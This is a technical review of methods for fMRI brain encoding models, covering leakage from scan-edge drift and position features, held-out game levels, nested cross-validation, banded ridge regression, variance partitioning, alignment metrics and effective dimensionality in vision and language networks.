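Holding out whole stories keeps a test scan's neighbours out of the training data, but it doesn't remove signals that recur in every scan. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes such a signal in a dataset of people listening to stories. An AI agent wrote features as readable computer code, and a fixed program fitted a ridge regression to them and returned the score. The program trained the regression on eight stories and evaluated it on three others, using scans from one person with one brain volume every two seconds.

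For most of the search, the agent's features described the words and scored below GPT-2 XL, which reached an average correlation of 0.079. Then the score rose from 0.067 to 0.104 in a single step, when the agent added features that encoded only how far into the story each word came. On their own, these features scored about 0.090, more than GPT-2 XL.

Mehta and colleagues traced the jump to the start and end of the scans. Averaged over voxels and scans, the signal starts abnormally high and ends abnormally low, whatever the story. Position features fitted to half of the scans gave predictions that had a correlation of 0.97 with the average curve of the other half. A regression can therefore learn the curve from the training stories and apply it to a new story. The same curve appeared in all three people in the dataset, and the jump appeared on ten further stories that the agent had never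 been scored on.

The dataset's creators had already cut ten volumes from each end of each scan, because of transient signals at the start and poor removal of slow drifts near the edges. In 2023, Antonello and co-workers noticed that some voxels still drifted during the first minute. Features that draw on a long stretch of earlier text can reflect how much text came before, so they can track this drift, which raised their measured performance by up to 20 per cent. Antonello and co-workers therefore excluded the first 100 seconds of each test story from the evaluation, and other groups adopted the rule.

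Under that rule, the end of the test story still counts toward the score, and both ends of the training stories are still used to fit the model. For studies that depend on context length or story position, Mehta and colleagues recommend trimming the edges of every scan by roughly 40 volumes, or 80 seconds, in both the training and test data. Short scans would lose a large share of their data. The shortest in their analysis had 157 volumes, so trimming would remove at least a quarter of it.

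The comparison between 0.090 and 0.079 comes from one person and three stories, and it doesn't show that GPT-2 XL's own score was inflated. The network received only each word and the ten words before it, which give little information about position in the story. Mehta and colleagues therefore think that most conclusions from this dataset still hold, because they depend on single words or short contexts. The risk is greater for networks that process thousands of words at once. Hadidi and colleagues also saw similar effects at the start of stories in the small listening dataset, where the effects overlapped with most of what GPT-2 XL predicted. The researchers could see what had caused the jump because the agent's features were readable, but the same gain in a network layer would have looked like better alignment with the brain.

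### New levels of Super Mario Bros.

Even a clean split usually tests the regression on the same kind of material it was fitted to. Harel, Paugam and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Brain Encoding*, also tested it on new material. Five people played 22 levels of the video game Super Mario Bros. in the scanner, for 84 hours in total. The researchers fitted ridge regressions to recordings from 20 of the levels, holding out 10 per cent of those playthroughs for an ordinary test. They used the other two levels, 5–1 and 6–3, only to test the regressions on new material.

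They compared three feature spaces of 3,872 columns each. The first was a layer of a small network they had trained to play the game by rewarding it for moving forward and surviving. The second was the same layer of the same network with random weights. The third was the games console's memory, the raw values that track everything in the game, compressed to the same number of columns.

On new playthroughs of the familiar levels, all three scored well, with $R^2$ reaching about 0.3 in visual and attention regions. The trained network scored slightly higher than the untrained one, and the console's memory scored lowest. On the two new levels, all the scores fell sharply. For most people and feature spaces, the fall was larger than any difference between the feature spaces, including those that would rank them on familiar levels. The high scores on familiar levels are also poor evidence of brain-like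 processing, because the memory of a 1980s console scored almost as well as a trained network.

A companion study, *Training neural networks from scratch in a videogame*, attributed the poor results on new levels to training the networks from scratch, but its reviewers disagreed about the cause. One objected that the untrained network had also failed on the new levels, so training could not be the cause, and suspected that the ridge regression had overfitted. Another rejected this explanation because the regression had not been fitted to either test set. This reviewer suggested that the two new levels might look very different from the rest or that the analysis contained an error, and asked for statistical tests of the drop in performance.

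The overfitting explanation seems stronger than the second reviewer allows. The ordinary test used new playthroughs of levels that were also in the training data, with the same scenery and enemies in the same places. A regression could do well on this test by linking the look of a particular spot to the brain activity that usually occurs there, but that link would be useless on a new level. The regression could do this with any features that preserve the picture on the screen, including those of an untrained network. But two new levels are too few to rule out that those levels were simply unusual.

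The same problem arises with photographs. If the training and test sets each contain a picture of the same dog on the same lawn, the two images have nearly identical features, and the regression will predict a response close to the one recorded for the training picture. Frames from one shot of a film are similar in the same way. This differs from the autocorrelation leak because a brain really does respond similarly to similar pictures, and no noise has passed between the sets. The score accurately measures how well the regression handles pictures close to those it was fitted on, but it is misleading when a researcher presents it as a measure of how well the network's features describe vision in general.

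### Choosing the penalty without the test data

A good split can still leak if researchers use the test data to make decisions. The penalty $\alpha$ is the most common case. Someone who tries 20 penalties and reports the one with the best test score has partly fitted the regression to the noise in the test set. Nested cross-validation prevents this by making the choice inside the training data. With the Pereira passages, it works as follows:

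1. Divide the passages into, say, five groups and set one group aside as the test set.
2. Divide the remaining passages again into inner training and validation sets, keeping each passage whole.
3. Fit the regression on the inner training set with each candidate penalty, and score it on the validation set. Repeat for the other inner divisions and keep the penalty with the best overall score.
4. Refit with that penalty on all the passages outside the test set, and predict the test set once.
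5. Repeat the procedure with each of the other groups as the test set, and combine the results.

With five outer groups, four inner groups and 20 penalties, this takes 400 inner fits and five final fits for every voxel. But every passage serves as test data once, which matters when a dataset has only 243 sentences.

The inner division also has to be contiguous. If neighbouring sentences fall on both sides of it, weights that overfit to particular passages do well in validation, and the procedure can choose too small a penalty. This lowers the final score rather than inflating it, and it puts networks with more columns at a disadvantage because more columns allow more overfitting.

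Scaling the features can also leak information from the test data into training. Researchers often rescale every column to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one before fitting the regression. Nastase pointed out that the preprint did this over the whole dataset, so the test data influenced the training features. The 2026 paper avoids this by calculating the average and standard deviation from the training scans alone and applying them to the test scans.

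Any other choice needs the same protection. Hadidi and colleagues followed the 2021 study in picking each network's best layer by its test score. To keep the comparison fair, they tried 48 smoothing widths for OASM, matching the 48 layers of GPT2-XL. They report nearly identical results when they made these choices on validation data instead. Mehta and colleagues faced a harder problem because their agent received its score after every revision and could adapt to the three evaluation stories over many rounds. As a safeguard, they withheld ten other stories from the agent.

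### Splits for sentences, stories and images

The right split depends on what the researcher wants to claim about new data. When sentences form passages, the passage is the smallest unit that can safely be assigned to the training or test set. Kauf and co-workers, the only group that had clearly reported using shuffled splits, saw an advantage in them because the training data then cover a wider range of meanings. Hadidi and colleagues reply that the Pereira data allow this coverage without shuffling. Each of the 24 topics in an experiment has three or four passages, so some can go into the training set and others into the test set. This split measures prediction for new passages on familiar topics. A claim about new topics would require holding out all the passages on a topic.

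Isolated sentences don't need to be grouped by passage, but sentences read one after another still share slow changes in the signal. Holding out whole scanner runs keeps sentences from the same run from appearing in both the training and test sets. A stricter test, which Nastase credits to Goldstein and co-workers, excludes from the test set any word that occurs in the training set. This shows whether the regression has found a relation between the network's features and brain responses that extends to new words, or has only stored a typical response for each word.

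For stories, researchers should hold out a whole story for testing, trim the scan edges, and report the score of position features alongside the network's score. If there is only one long story, the test set has to be a block from it, with a gap of several scans on either side, because the delayed copies of the features carry information about words before the boundary into the scans after it. The network's context also has to restart at the boundary, or its features for the first test sentences will depend on training text.

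Autocorrelation is less of a danger when separate photographs are shown in random order, because a photograph's features then carry no information about when it appeared. The main precaution is to keep all showings of a photograph and its near-duplicates on the same side of the split. Researchers can look for near-duplicates by finding the most similar training image for each test image, both in pixels and in the network's features. They can also check whether the encoding score falls as that similarity falls. For film, whole scenes or whole films should stay on the same side.

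A test on another dataset goes further, because the photographs, the people and the scanner all change. Mehta and colleagues chose hand-written image features using one set of photographs and five people, then scored the same features on a second dataset with other people. They fitted new regression weights for each person, so the test showed only that the features transferred. Testing the weights requires showing the same people new kinds of stimuli, as in the Mario study. Harel and colleagues cite a 2025 dataset by Gifford and co-workers that provides responses to synthetic images for this purpose.

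## Choosing the regression from features to voxels

Even with a clean split, the score depends on the regression, which determines which relations between a layer and a voxel can count as a match. Take the layer from the rotation example, with one unit for colour and one for size, each either 1 or −1. Suppose a voxel responds to large red objects and small green ones, so its response is colour multiplied by size. This response is uncorrelated with either unit, and a linear regression predicts none of it, even though the two units together determine it exactly. A regression that can multiply its inputs predicts the voxel perfectly, but the layer then scores well because of a feature that only the regression computed.

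A more flexible regression is less likely to miss information that is in the layer, but more likely to build features that the network doesn't have.

### What each regression allows

| Regression | Relation it allows between layer and voxel | Does rotating the units change the predictions? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | Any weighted sum of units | No |
| Ridge | Any weighted sum, with a charge for large weights | No |
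| Banded ridge | Any weighted sum, with a separate charge for each group of features | Not if the rotation stays within a group |
| Partial least squares | A weighted sum built from a few directions in the layer | No |
| Sparse regression (lasso) | A weighted sum of few units | Yes |
| Non-negative regression | A weighted sum without negative weights | Yes |
| One-to-one matching | A single unit, rescaled | Yes |
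| Nonlinear map, such as a small network | Curves and interactions between units | Usually not |

Ordinary least squares rarely works for network layers. Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022) explain in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* that it has infinitely many solutions when features outnumber scans, and that most of them predict new data badly. Ridge regression avoids this problem and is also fast. A typical dataset has about 100,000 voxels, and the slowest step of the ridge calculation is done once for all of them, whereas the lasso's computing time grows with every voxel.

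Partial least squares finds the direction in the layer whose activity varies most closely with the voxel's response, then finds further directions in what remains, and uses only the first few. Limiting the number of directions constrains the fit, as the penalty does in ridge regression. Researchers can also fit many voxels together so that they share directions, but the model may then predict voxels with unusual preferences poorly.

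The choice of penalty may not matter much for a single feature space. *Behavior measures are predicted by how information is encoded* (2021) cites earlier evidence that different penalties give similar fMRI results if researchers tune each one by cross-validation. The choice matters more when a regression combines feature spaces of very different sizes.

### One sentence-length column beside 1,600 network columns

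Researchers often add a simple feature to a network layer to see how much of the layer's score the simple feature can account for. Feghhi and colleagues did this by adding sentence length, a single column, to GPT2-XL layers with 1,600 columns each. They avoided ordinary ridge regression because it can be biased against small feature spaces.

The ridge formula shows where the bias comes from. If the directions in the features are uncorrelated, and direction $j$ has a sum of squares $s_j$ over the training scans, ridge regression multiplies its least-squares weight by

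$$\frac{s_j}{s_j + \alpha} .$$

Suppose there are 300 training sentences and every column has a variance of 1. The length column has a sum of squares of 300. The network columns have a total of 480,000, and if this is spread evenly over 100 directions, each direction has 4,800. Any shared penalty therefore shrinks the weight on length more than the weights on the network directions.

The two groups also need different penalties. In this setting, the best penalty for a direction is the noise variance divided by the square of its true weight. If the noise variance is 1, length adds 0.05 to the variance of the voxel's response, and the network adds 0.1, again spread evenly across its directions, then the best penalty is 20 for length but 16,000 for the network, because each network direction has a tiny true weight. If the groups share a penalty, the best compromise is about 15,000, and length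 keeps only 2 per cent of its weight. The table gives the approximate scores to expect on new sentences. All the numbers are invented.

| Features in the regression | Penalty | Expected $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 22 | 0.041 |
| Network alone | 16,800 | 0.019 |
| Both, shared penalty | 15,000 | 0.022 |
| Both, separate penalties | 20 and 16,000 | 0.061 |

With a shared penalty, adding the network's features to the length column roughly halves the score. Adding length to the network's features raises the score by only 0.003, so a researcher could easily conclude that length is unimportant, even though length alone predicts the voxel twice as well as the network does.

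Banded ridge regression repairs this by giving each group $i$ its own penalty. It minimises

$$\Big\lVert \mathbf{y} - \sum_i X_i \mathbf{w}_i \Big\rVert^2 + \sum_i \alpha_i \lVert \mathbf{w}_i \rVert^2 .$$

In the example, length now keeps 94 per cent of its weight. *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Enhance and Explain Brain Encoding Performance* (2025) points out that with only one group, the method is the same as ordinary ridge regression. *Neural encoding of linguistic features during natural sentence reading* lists reasons besides size to separate groups, namely differences in units, correlation, sparsity and predictive power. It also notes that most earlier models combining feature spaces used a single penalty.

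Dupré la Tour and colleagues show that banded ridge regression also selects among feature groups. A group that predicts nothing, or only repeats what another group predicts, gets such a large penalty that it drops out. The drawback is that the search for penalties grows quickly with the number of groups. With 20 candidate penalties per group, two groups have 400 combinations and five have 3.2 million. Feghhi and colleagues therefore tried up to 1,000 random settings of the groups' relative scales. They warn that in small, noisy datasets a group can improve predictions on the validation data but lower the test score.

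### Linear and nonlinear maps

In *Beyond linear regression*, Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022) discuss three theoretical arguments for linear maps: they make feature sets easier to compare, their weights seem easier to interpret, and they resemble what another brain area could read out from a region. Dupré la Tour and colleagues add that, with a linear map, features get credit only for what they represent explicitly. The pixels of a photograph determine which objects it shows, so a powerful nonlinear map could use pixels to predict responses in a region that responds to object categories.

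Ivanova and colleagues reply that these arguments hold only for some research goals. Someone who wants to know whether a region carries any information about a set of features, or to build an accurate simulator of the brain for virtual experiments, can use any map that predicts held-out data. But a researcher who asks whether a region is more like an early or a late layer needs a restricted map, because a powerful one could turn the early layer's features into the late layer's and erase the difference. The argument about reading out information applies only to decoding models, and real neurons probably read from few inputs and do so nonlinearly.

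One proposal is to judge maps from features to voxels by their complexity instead of dividing them into linear and nonlinear. One measure of complexity is the number of training samples a map needs to reach a given accuracy. Researchers can estimate it by fitting the map to growing portions of the data, which also helps them tell a wrong hypothesis from a dataset that is too small.

By this reasoning, researchers can use any map to test whether a layer carries information about a voxel, but to test whether the layer and the brain share a representation, they need a map too simple to create that representation itself.

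A nonlinear map may add little when the features come from a deep network. In *Jacobian-Based Interpretation of Nonlinear Neural Encoding Model*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2025) predicted four people's responses to photographs from the last layer of CLIP's image network. They compared two maps with four layers of weights each, only one of which had nonlinear steps between the layers. The two maps predicted about equally well across the brain, and both came close to the noise ceiling in many voxels.

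This tie doesn't show that the brain responds linearly to images, because CLIP had already transformed the images nonlinearly, leaving little nonlinearity for the regression to capture. Gao and colleagues therefore measured how much the slopes of the fitted nonlinear map varied between images, and found more variation in higher visual areas than in primary visual cortex. Their index is the standard deviation, across images, of the distance from the average slope, so it can miss some nonlinearity. If a map has a slope of 0 for half the images and 1 for the other half, that distance is always 0.5 and the index is zero.

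### Regressions that depend on the choice of units

A layer and its rotation get the same ridge score, but they can get different scores from regressions that restrict individual weights. In the rotation example, ridge regression recovered colour from the rotated layer's mixed units, A and B, by weighting them 0.71 and −0.71.

Non-negative regression cannot use the negative weight, so it predicts from unit A alone, and the correlation on a balanced set of objects falls from 1 to 0.71. One-to-one matching gives the same result. The lasso penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for the original layer but 1.41 for the same prediction from the rotated layer, so it shrinks the rotated layer's predictions more. With a penalty of 4, the correlation stays at 1 for both layers, but $R^2$ is 0.94 for the original layer and 0.88 for the rotated one.

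Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a compromise in which each unit gets one weight for the whole region instead of a separate weight for every voxel. The regression can then change how much each unit counts but can't mix units into new features. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) compares two artificial networks, using a lasso-type penalty to look for a small set of units in one network that predicts a concept found in the other.

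A researcher could use such a regression to test a layer's units directly, by scoring the original layer and many randomly rotated copies of it. If the original consistently scored higher, its units would match the voxels better than arbitrary mixtures of them do. This would be evidence that the units are a special set of axes, but someone would still have to describe what each unit responds to and check the description.

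We could conclude little from a negative result, because a voxel pools many neurons. Even if every neuron had an exact counterpart in the network, predicting a voxel whose neurons have different preferences would take several units.

### Reading the fitted weights

Regression weights are an unreliable guide to what a voxel encodes, though researchers often want to use them for this in addition to the score. Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain that a weight reflects what a feature contributes alongside all the other features in the regression, so it can be large for a feature that carries no information about the response.

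For example, suppose one unit responds to colour plus lighting and another to lighting alone, and that colour and lighting are unrelated. The response of a voxel that is sensitive only to colour equals the first unit's response minus the second's. Least squares therefore gives the lighting unit a weight of −1, although lighting has no correlation with the voxel's response. The lighting unit helps only by cancelling the lighting in the first unit. A map of the weights would wrongly suggest that bright light suppresses the voxel.

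An informative feature can also get a small weight. If a layer contains $k$ identical units, each with sum of squares $s$, ridge regression gives each one the weight

$$\frac{c}{ks + \alpha} ,$$

where $c$ is the sum of the products of the unit's activations and the voxel's responses. Ten copies of a unit each get roughly a tenth of the weight that one would get alone if the penalty is small. The lasso may instead pick one copy arbitrarily and give the rest zero. The penalty distorts comparisons too, as in the sentence-length example, where the shared penalty removed 98 per cent of the weight on the better predictor.

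Kriegeskorte and Douglas therefore recommend interpreting the accuracy of whole models instead of individual weights.

### Dividing the score between groups of features

Variance partitioning follows this advice by comparing the scores of regressions with and without a group of features. For groups $A$ and $B$, it calculates

$$\text{unique to } A = R^2_{AB} - R^2_B , \qquad \text{shared} = R^2_A + R^2_B - R^2_{AB} .$$

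The unique part is what the regression loses when researchers remove $A$. The shared part is what either group can predict without the other.

These quantities are only as accurate as the regressions used to compute them. In the sentence-length example, the network and the length column are uncorrelated, so the part they share should be zero. With a single penalty for both, however, the shared part is 0.041 + 0.019 − 0.022 = 0.038, and the part unique to the network is −0.019. This would suggest that length explains everything the network predicts. With separate penalties, the shared part is close to zero and the network's unique part is 0.020.

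Even with a good fit, the shared part of the variance can be negative. In the lighting example, the colour-plus-lighting unit alone explains half of the variance, the lighting unit alone explains none, and together they explain all of it. The lighting unit's unique part is then 0.5, and the shared part is −0.5. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) uses the same formula for unique variance and notes that the formula assumes independent contributions. The paper also uses Shapley values, which relax this assumption by averaging a group's gain over every order in which the groups could enter the regression.

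The number of parts also grows quickly. With $m$ groups there are $2^m - 1$ parts, so three groups give seven parts and ten give 1,023. Dupré la Tour and colleagues instead propose a method that gives each group a single share of the joint score, with computation that grows only in proportion to the number of groups.

How researchers build the features can even reverse the result. In *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts*, Nadolskis, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2026) measured how much an image network improves predictions of visual cortex beyond features from a written description of the photograph. They used scans of two people who had each seen 10,000 photographs three times, and fitted banded ridge regressions throughout. They calculated the gain as the correlation for image and text features together minus the correlation for text alone, both adjusted for the noise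 ceiling.

In regions that respond to places, the image network added more to a short caption than to a long narrative, by 0.012 in one person and 0.015 in the other. The narratives had about 41 words and the captions about 10, so this difference alone doesn't show that narratives capture more of what these regions represent. When Nadolskis and colleagues joined four captions to match the length, the difference reversed to −0.031 and −0.023. All six regions they examined shifted in the same direction, although the photographs, scans and image features had not changed.

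Most of the reversed difference came from the text-only regressions, where four captions predicted the place regions better than a narrative did, by 0.049 and 0.038. The joint models differed by only 0.018 and 0.015. Length may not be the only cause, because the four captions also came from different people and partly repeated one another.

In a further test, they replaced the nouns, verbs and other content words with words unrelated to the photograph. The length-matched difference in the face regions was still −0.062 and −0.052, so such a difference can arise without the words that identify what is in the photograph. Anyone reporting a unique contribution should therefore report the scores used in the subtraction and repeat the analysis with the features built another way.

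### Rankings that change with the measure

The choice of regression can change which of two networks looks more brain-like. Suppose all the voxels in a region respond only to colour. One layer has the mixed units A and B, and the other has a single unit whose value is 1 for large red objects, 0.5 for small red ones, −0.5 for large green ones and −1 for small green ones.

The third measure in the table is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which uses no regression in its basic form. It calculates how much the brain's responses differ for every pair of stimuli, does the same for the layer, and correlates the two sets of differences. This example uses squared distances.

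| Measure | Units A and B | Single graded unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, $r$ | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| One-to-one matching, $r$ | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| RSA | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The first layer scores higher under ridge regression because a weighted sum of its units gives colour exactly. The second scores higher under one-to-one matching, because no single unit in the first layer tracks colour well, and under RSA, because half of the first layer's variance comes from size, which does not affect the region's responses.

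Real comparisons show similar disagreements. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) and Soni et al. (2024) both found that different measures rank models inconsistently. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) compares regression with RSA and finds that neither is best in every case. In *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function with Generative Modeling*, Vafaii (2023) compared networks with motion-sensitive neurons in monkeys and concluded that brain alignment "requires more than just linear regression performance".

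Fitting can also make networks look alike. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine network designs with the responses of human inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, to 62 object images. They used RSA, and in some analyses they also fitted weights to combinations of each network's features. After training and fitting, all nine designs predicted the region well. This is evidence that all nine contain relevant information, but it gives little reason to prefer one design as a model of the brain.

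*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) adjusted artificial data to maximise their similarity scores with neural recordings. As the scores rose, the data first reproduced the strongest single pattern of variation in the recordings. High scores did not guarantee that the data encoded task-relevant information as the neurons did, even with some forms of cross-validated, penalised linear regression. The paper also found no fixed threshold for a good score, because the threshold depended on the measure and the dataset.

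## Controlling for the number and spread of features

Even with the same scans, split and regression, one layer can outscore another because it has more columns or because its activations vary along more directions. These two confounds need separate controls. For example, every layer of GPT2-XL has 1,600 columns, but one layer's activations could vary mostly along a few directions while another's vary along hundreds.

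### What extra columns do to the score

Least squares can fit pure noise if it has enough columns. Suppose a voxel's recordings are independent, normally distributed noise, and researchers fit $p$ features to $n$ scans, along with a constant that absorbs the average. Without the average, the recordings can vary in $n-1$ directions. The features reach $p$ of these directions if none of the columns is redundant. Noise favours no direction, so the expected variance explained on the training scans is

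$$\mathbb{E}[R^2_{\text{train}}] = \frac{p}{n-1} .$$

With 100 features and the 384 sentences of the larger Pereira experiment, this is 100/383, or about 0.26. The fitted and recorded signals would correlate at about 0.5, even though the features carry no information about the voxel. With 383 features, the fit would be perfect.

Held-out testing removes this inflation, because the model was not fitted to the noise in the test scans. The expected correlation drops to zero. $R^2$ falls below zero, to about −0.36 if the 100 features are also normally distributed noise, because the predictions add error. Useless features therefore tend to lower a held-out score, and a penalty limits this drop.

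A larger feature space is also more likely to contain a direction that really predicts the voxel, and held-out testing does not remove this advantage. Suppose the stimuli vary equally along 1,000 independent directions, and a voxel responds to a random combination of them. A layer that captures 100 of these directions, chosen without regard to the brain, can explain 10 per cent of the voxel's variance on average. A layer that captures 500, chosen the same way, can explain 50 per cent. The second layer predicts responses to new stimuli better only because it captures more directions, not because those directions are more brain-like.

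The amount of data determines how much of this advantage appears in the score. With 10,000 training images, least squares would give an expected $R^2$ of about 0.09 for the smaller layer and 0.47 for the larger one. With 384 images, the smaller layer would score about −0.22, and the larger one would have too many features for least squares.

The number of features in a layer has not explained real scores well. The 2019 paper on CORnet-S, a compact image network modelled on the brain's visual areas, found no consistent link between a layer's number of features and its score. One likely reason is that many features in a layer are nearly identical, so the count is a poor measure of how many directions the regression can use.

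### Effective dimensionality

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a layer's activations vary most, then the direction with the most remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. The variances along these directions are the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ of the layer's covariance matrix. The usual measure of effective dimensionality is the participation ratio,

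$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2} .$$

It equals 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and it equals the number of columns if every direction has the same variance. The two layers below both have four columns and a total variance of 10.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 9.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Square of their sum | 100 | 100 |
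| Sum of their squares | 30 | 94.12 |
| Participation ratio | 3.33 | 1.06 |
| Weight that ridge regression keeps on the weakest direction | 75% | 23% |

The last row gives the share of the least-squares weight that remains with 300 training scans and a penalty of 100. If a voxel follows the weakest direction, Layer 1 will predict it much better than Layer 2 under these conditions. With unlimited data, the penalty would hardly matter and both layers could predict the voxel equally well. The participation ratio therefore reflects how many directions a regression can easily use, not how much information a layer contains.

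Scaling can greatly change the participation ratio. If the four directions of Layer 2 are also its columns, rescaling each column to a variance of 1 raises the ratio from 1.06 to 4. Researchers should report whether they measured it before or after scaling. Rotating a layer leaves every eigenvalue unchanged, so a layer with readable units can have the same participation ratio as one with unreadable units.

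A network with more directions also doesn't necessarily have more that someone can describe. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) looked for the photographs that most strongly drove individual dimensions of one person's V1 responses. The second dimension seemed to respond most to aeroplanes and trains, and the third to flowers in vases, although the researchers suspected simpler features behind both, such as orientation. They found no interpretable pattern in the higher-numbered dimensions they sampled, which went up to the 1,024th. These are dimensions of brain activity, but the same difficulty could easily arise in a network whose score depends on many weak components.

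### Do high-dimensional vision models score higher?

In *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, Elmoznino and Bonner (2024) found a strong positive relationship between effective dimensionality and encoding scores. They examined 568 layers from 46 image networks, most of which were versions of one design, ResNet. They estimated each layer's effective dimensionality from its activations for 10,000 photographs. They first averaged each channel (a set of units that respond to the same feature in different parts of the image) over the whole image, so that the measure would depend on the variety of features and not on where they appear.

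They then predicted electrode recordings from inferior temporal cortex in two monkeys that had seen 3,200 images, and fMRI responses in four people who had seen 810 objects. They first reduced each layer's features to 1,000 principal components, estimated from a separate set of photographs, so the number of predictors couldn't explain the result. The relationship also held among networks compared at the same layer, where all had the same number of units. It held separately for networks trained with labels, networks trained without labels and untrained networks. It also appeared in a representational similarity analysis, which fits no weights. It was strongest in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex and absent from their V1.

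The fMRI result is less secure than the monkey result. For the fMRI data, the researchers used least squares with 1,000 components and at most 720 training images, so the data did not determine a unique set of weights. For the monkey data, they used partial least squares with 25 components, which avoids this problem.

Elmoznino and Bonner explain the relationship with a simulation in which a brain and a model each draw their directions from a common pool. A model with only one direction scores well only if the brain has that direction too, while a model with very many will probably include some of the brain's, even if the two are only loosely aligned. They also point out that, by the same reasoning, high-dimensional models should predict brain activity better even if the brain's own representation is low-dimensional. A high score from such a model is therefore weak evidence that the brain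 represents images in the same way.

Conwell and co-workers found no relationship between effective dimensionality and scores across a varied set of trained networks. Elmoznino and Bonner reply that this set mixed convolutional networks with transformers and other designs, and that architecture affects the eigenvalues regardless of what a network has learned. Conwell and co-workers also counted variation across the image, and doing so weakened the relationship in Elmoznino and Bonner's own data. The reply is reasonable, but it narrows the claim. If effective dimensionality is comparable only between networks of similar design, researchers can't use it to correct a ranking that includes different designs, and they often want to compare different designs.

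### Separating spread from alignment

Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, give a formula that explains why effective dimensionality can predict the score in one set of networks and fail in another. For ridge regression with $n$ training stimuli, the expected share of the response variance that the model fails to predict is

$$E(n) = \sum_i W_i\,E_i(n), \qquad E_i(n) = \frac{\kappa^2}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{1}{(n\lambda_i + \kappa)^2} .$$

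Here $W_i$ is the share of the neural responses' variance that lies along the layer's $i$-th principal direction, so the $W_i$ measure how well the layer and the brain are aligned. $E_i(n)$ is the factor by which the error along that direction shrinks with training. It depends on the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ and on $\kappa$ and $\gamma$, which are the same for every direction and follow from the penalty, the eigenvalues and the amount of data. The regression learns high-variance directions first.

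As an invented example, suppose a layer has one strong direction and one weak one, and training leaves 10 per cent of the initial error along the strong direction and 80 per cent along the weak one. If 90 per cent of a voxel's variance lies along the strong direction, the total error is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17. If 90 per cent lies along the weak direction, the total error is 0.73. The layer's eigenvalues and participation ratio are the same in both cases.

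Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on 516 layers from 32 image networks. They used these layers to predict the firing rates of neurons in V1, V2, V4 and inferior temporal cortex, and used no fMRI data. The errors the formula predicted closely matched the measured errors, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 for V4 and inferior temporal cortex and 0.9 for V1 and V2. Effective dimensionality alone was not well correlated with the error.

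They then combined the eigenvalues of one layer with the alignment of another and calculated the error each combination would have. For V1, the eigenvalues of early layers gave lower errors, whichever layer supplied the alignment. For inferior temporal cortex, the alignment of late layers gave lower errors, and alignment also explained why a trained network did better than an untrained one. So the spread of variance matters in some comparisons and very little in others, and a single number computed from the eigenvalues cannot distinguish the two cases.

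This helps reconcile the two studies, which both used inferior temporal responses to 3,200 images from the public benchmark Brain-Score. Elmoznino and Bonner compared mostly similar networks, so differences in effective dimensionality could dominate. Canatar and colleagues included transformers and networks with recurrent connections, and they kept the spatial detail in every layer. In their theory, eigenvalues and alignment can vary together or independently, so a strong correlation in one collection of networks might not appear in another.

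The formula also shows how different errors can produce equal scores. Canatar and colleagues apply the participation ratio to the error terms $W_iE_i(n)$ to measure how many directions contribute to the total. Terms of 0.09 and 0.08 add up to 0.17 and give a ratio of 1.99, while terms of 0.16 and 0.01 give the same total but a ratio of 1.12. In V2, V4 and inferior temporal cortex, networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images scored about the same as standard ones, but their errors were concentrated in fewer directions. The theory assumes that brain responses contain no noise, so researchers would need to extend it before applying it directly to single fMRI recordings.

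### Rich features and high dimension in language models

Researchers disagree about what a high-dimensional layer of a language model contains. According to Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Antonello and Huth argued in 2022 that language models predict the brain because they learn general features that are useful for many purposes. On this view, a good score for a network that predicts the next word is no evidence that the brain also works by predicting the next word. Schaeffer and co-workers (2024) went further and treated high dimensionality itself as a reason for good prediction. In their paper's title, they ask whether maximizing regression scores teaches us about the brain at all.

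Cheng and colleagues tested both ideas using fMRI recordings of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of stories. They scored the layers of six language models and three speech models. For each layer, they estimated the intrinsic dimension, a measure that allows for curved shapes. For example, a coiled thread has an intrinsic dimension of 1, even though its principal components extend in three directions.

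They estimate the number of dimensions from the distances between neighbouring points. If a point's neighbours evenly fill a space of $d$ dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance $r$ is proportional to $r^d$. The distance to the $2k$-th neighbour is then about $2^{1/d}$ times the distance to the $k$-th. A ratio of 1.41 therefore suggests two dimensions, and a ratio of 1.07 suggests about ten. They calculated these estimates from each language model's activations for 10,000 random passages of 20 words, not from the stories used in the scanner.

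Across all layers and models, intrinsic dimension had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the fMRI score. Within single language models the correlation ranged from 0.33 to 0.94, and in one speech model it was −0.14. The participation ratio tracked the score less reliably. Its correlation with one person's scores was 0.82 to 0.94 in three language models but −0.05 in a fourth, Pythia-6.9b, where intrinsic dimension correlated well with the scores. A researcher who controlled only for the participation ratio could therefore miss differences in dimension that track the score.

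Next-word prediction explained the fMRI scores less well than intrinsic dimension did. The last layer of each language model was the best at predicting the next word, but the layers that best predicted brain responses lay 40 to 70 per cent of the way through the network. In a regression that included both intrinsic dimension and next-word error, an increase of one standard deviation in intrinsic dimension was associated with an increase of 0.63 standard deviations in the fMRI score, while next-word error had almost no effect. This supports Antonello and Huth's argument, but leaves open whether the score depends on the features themselves or only on how many dimensions they fill.

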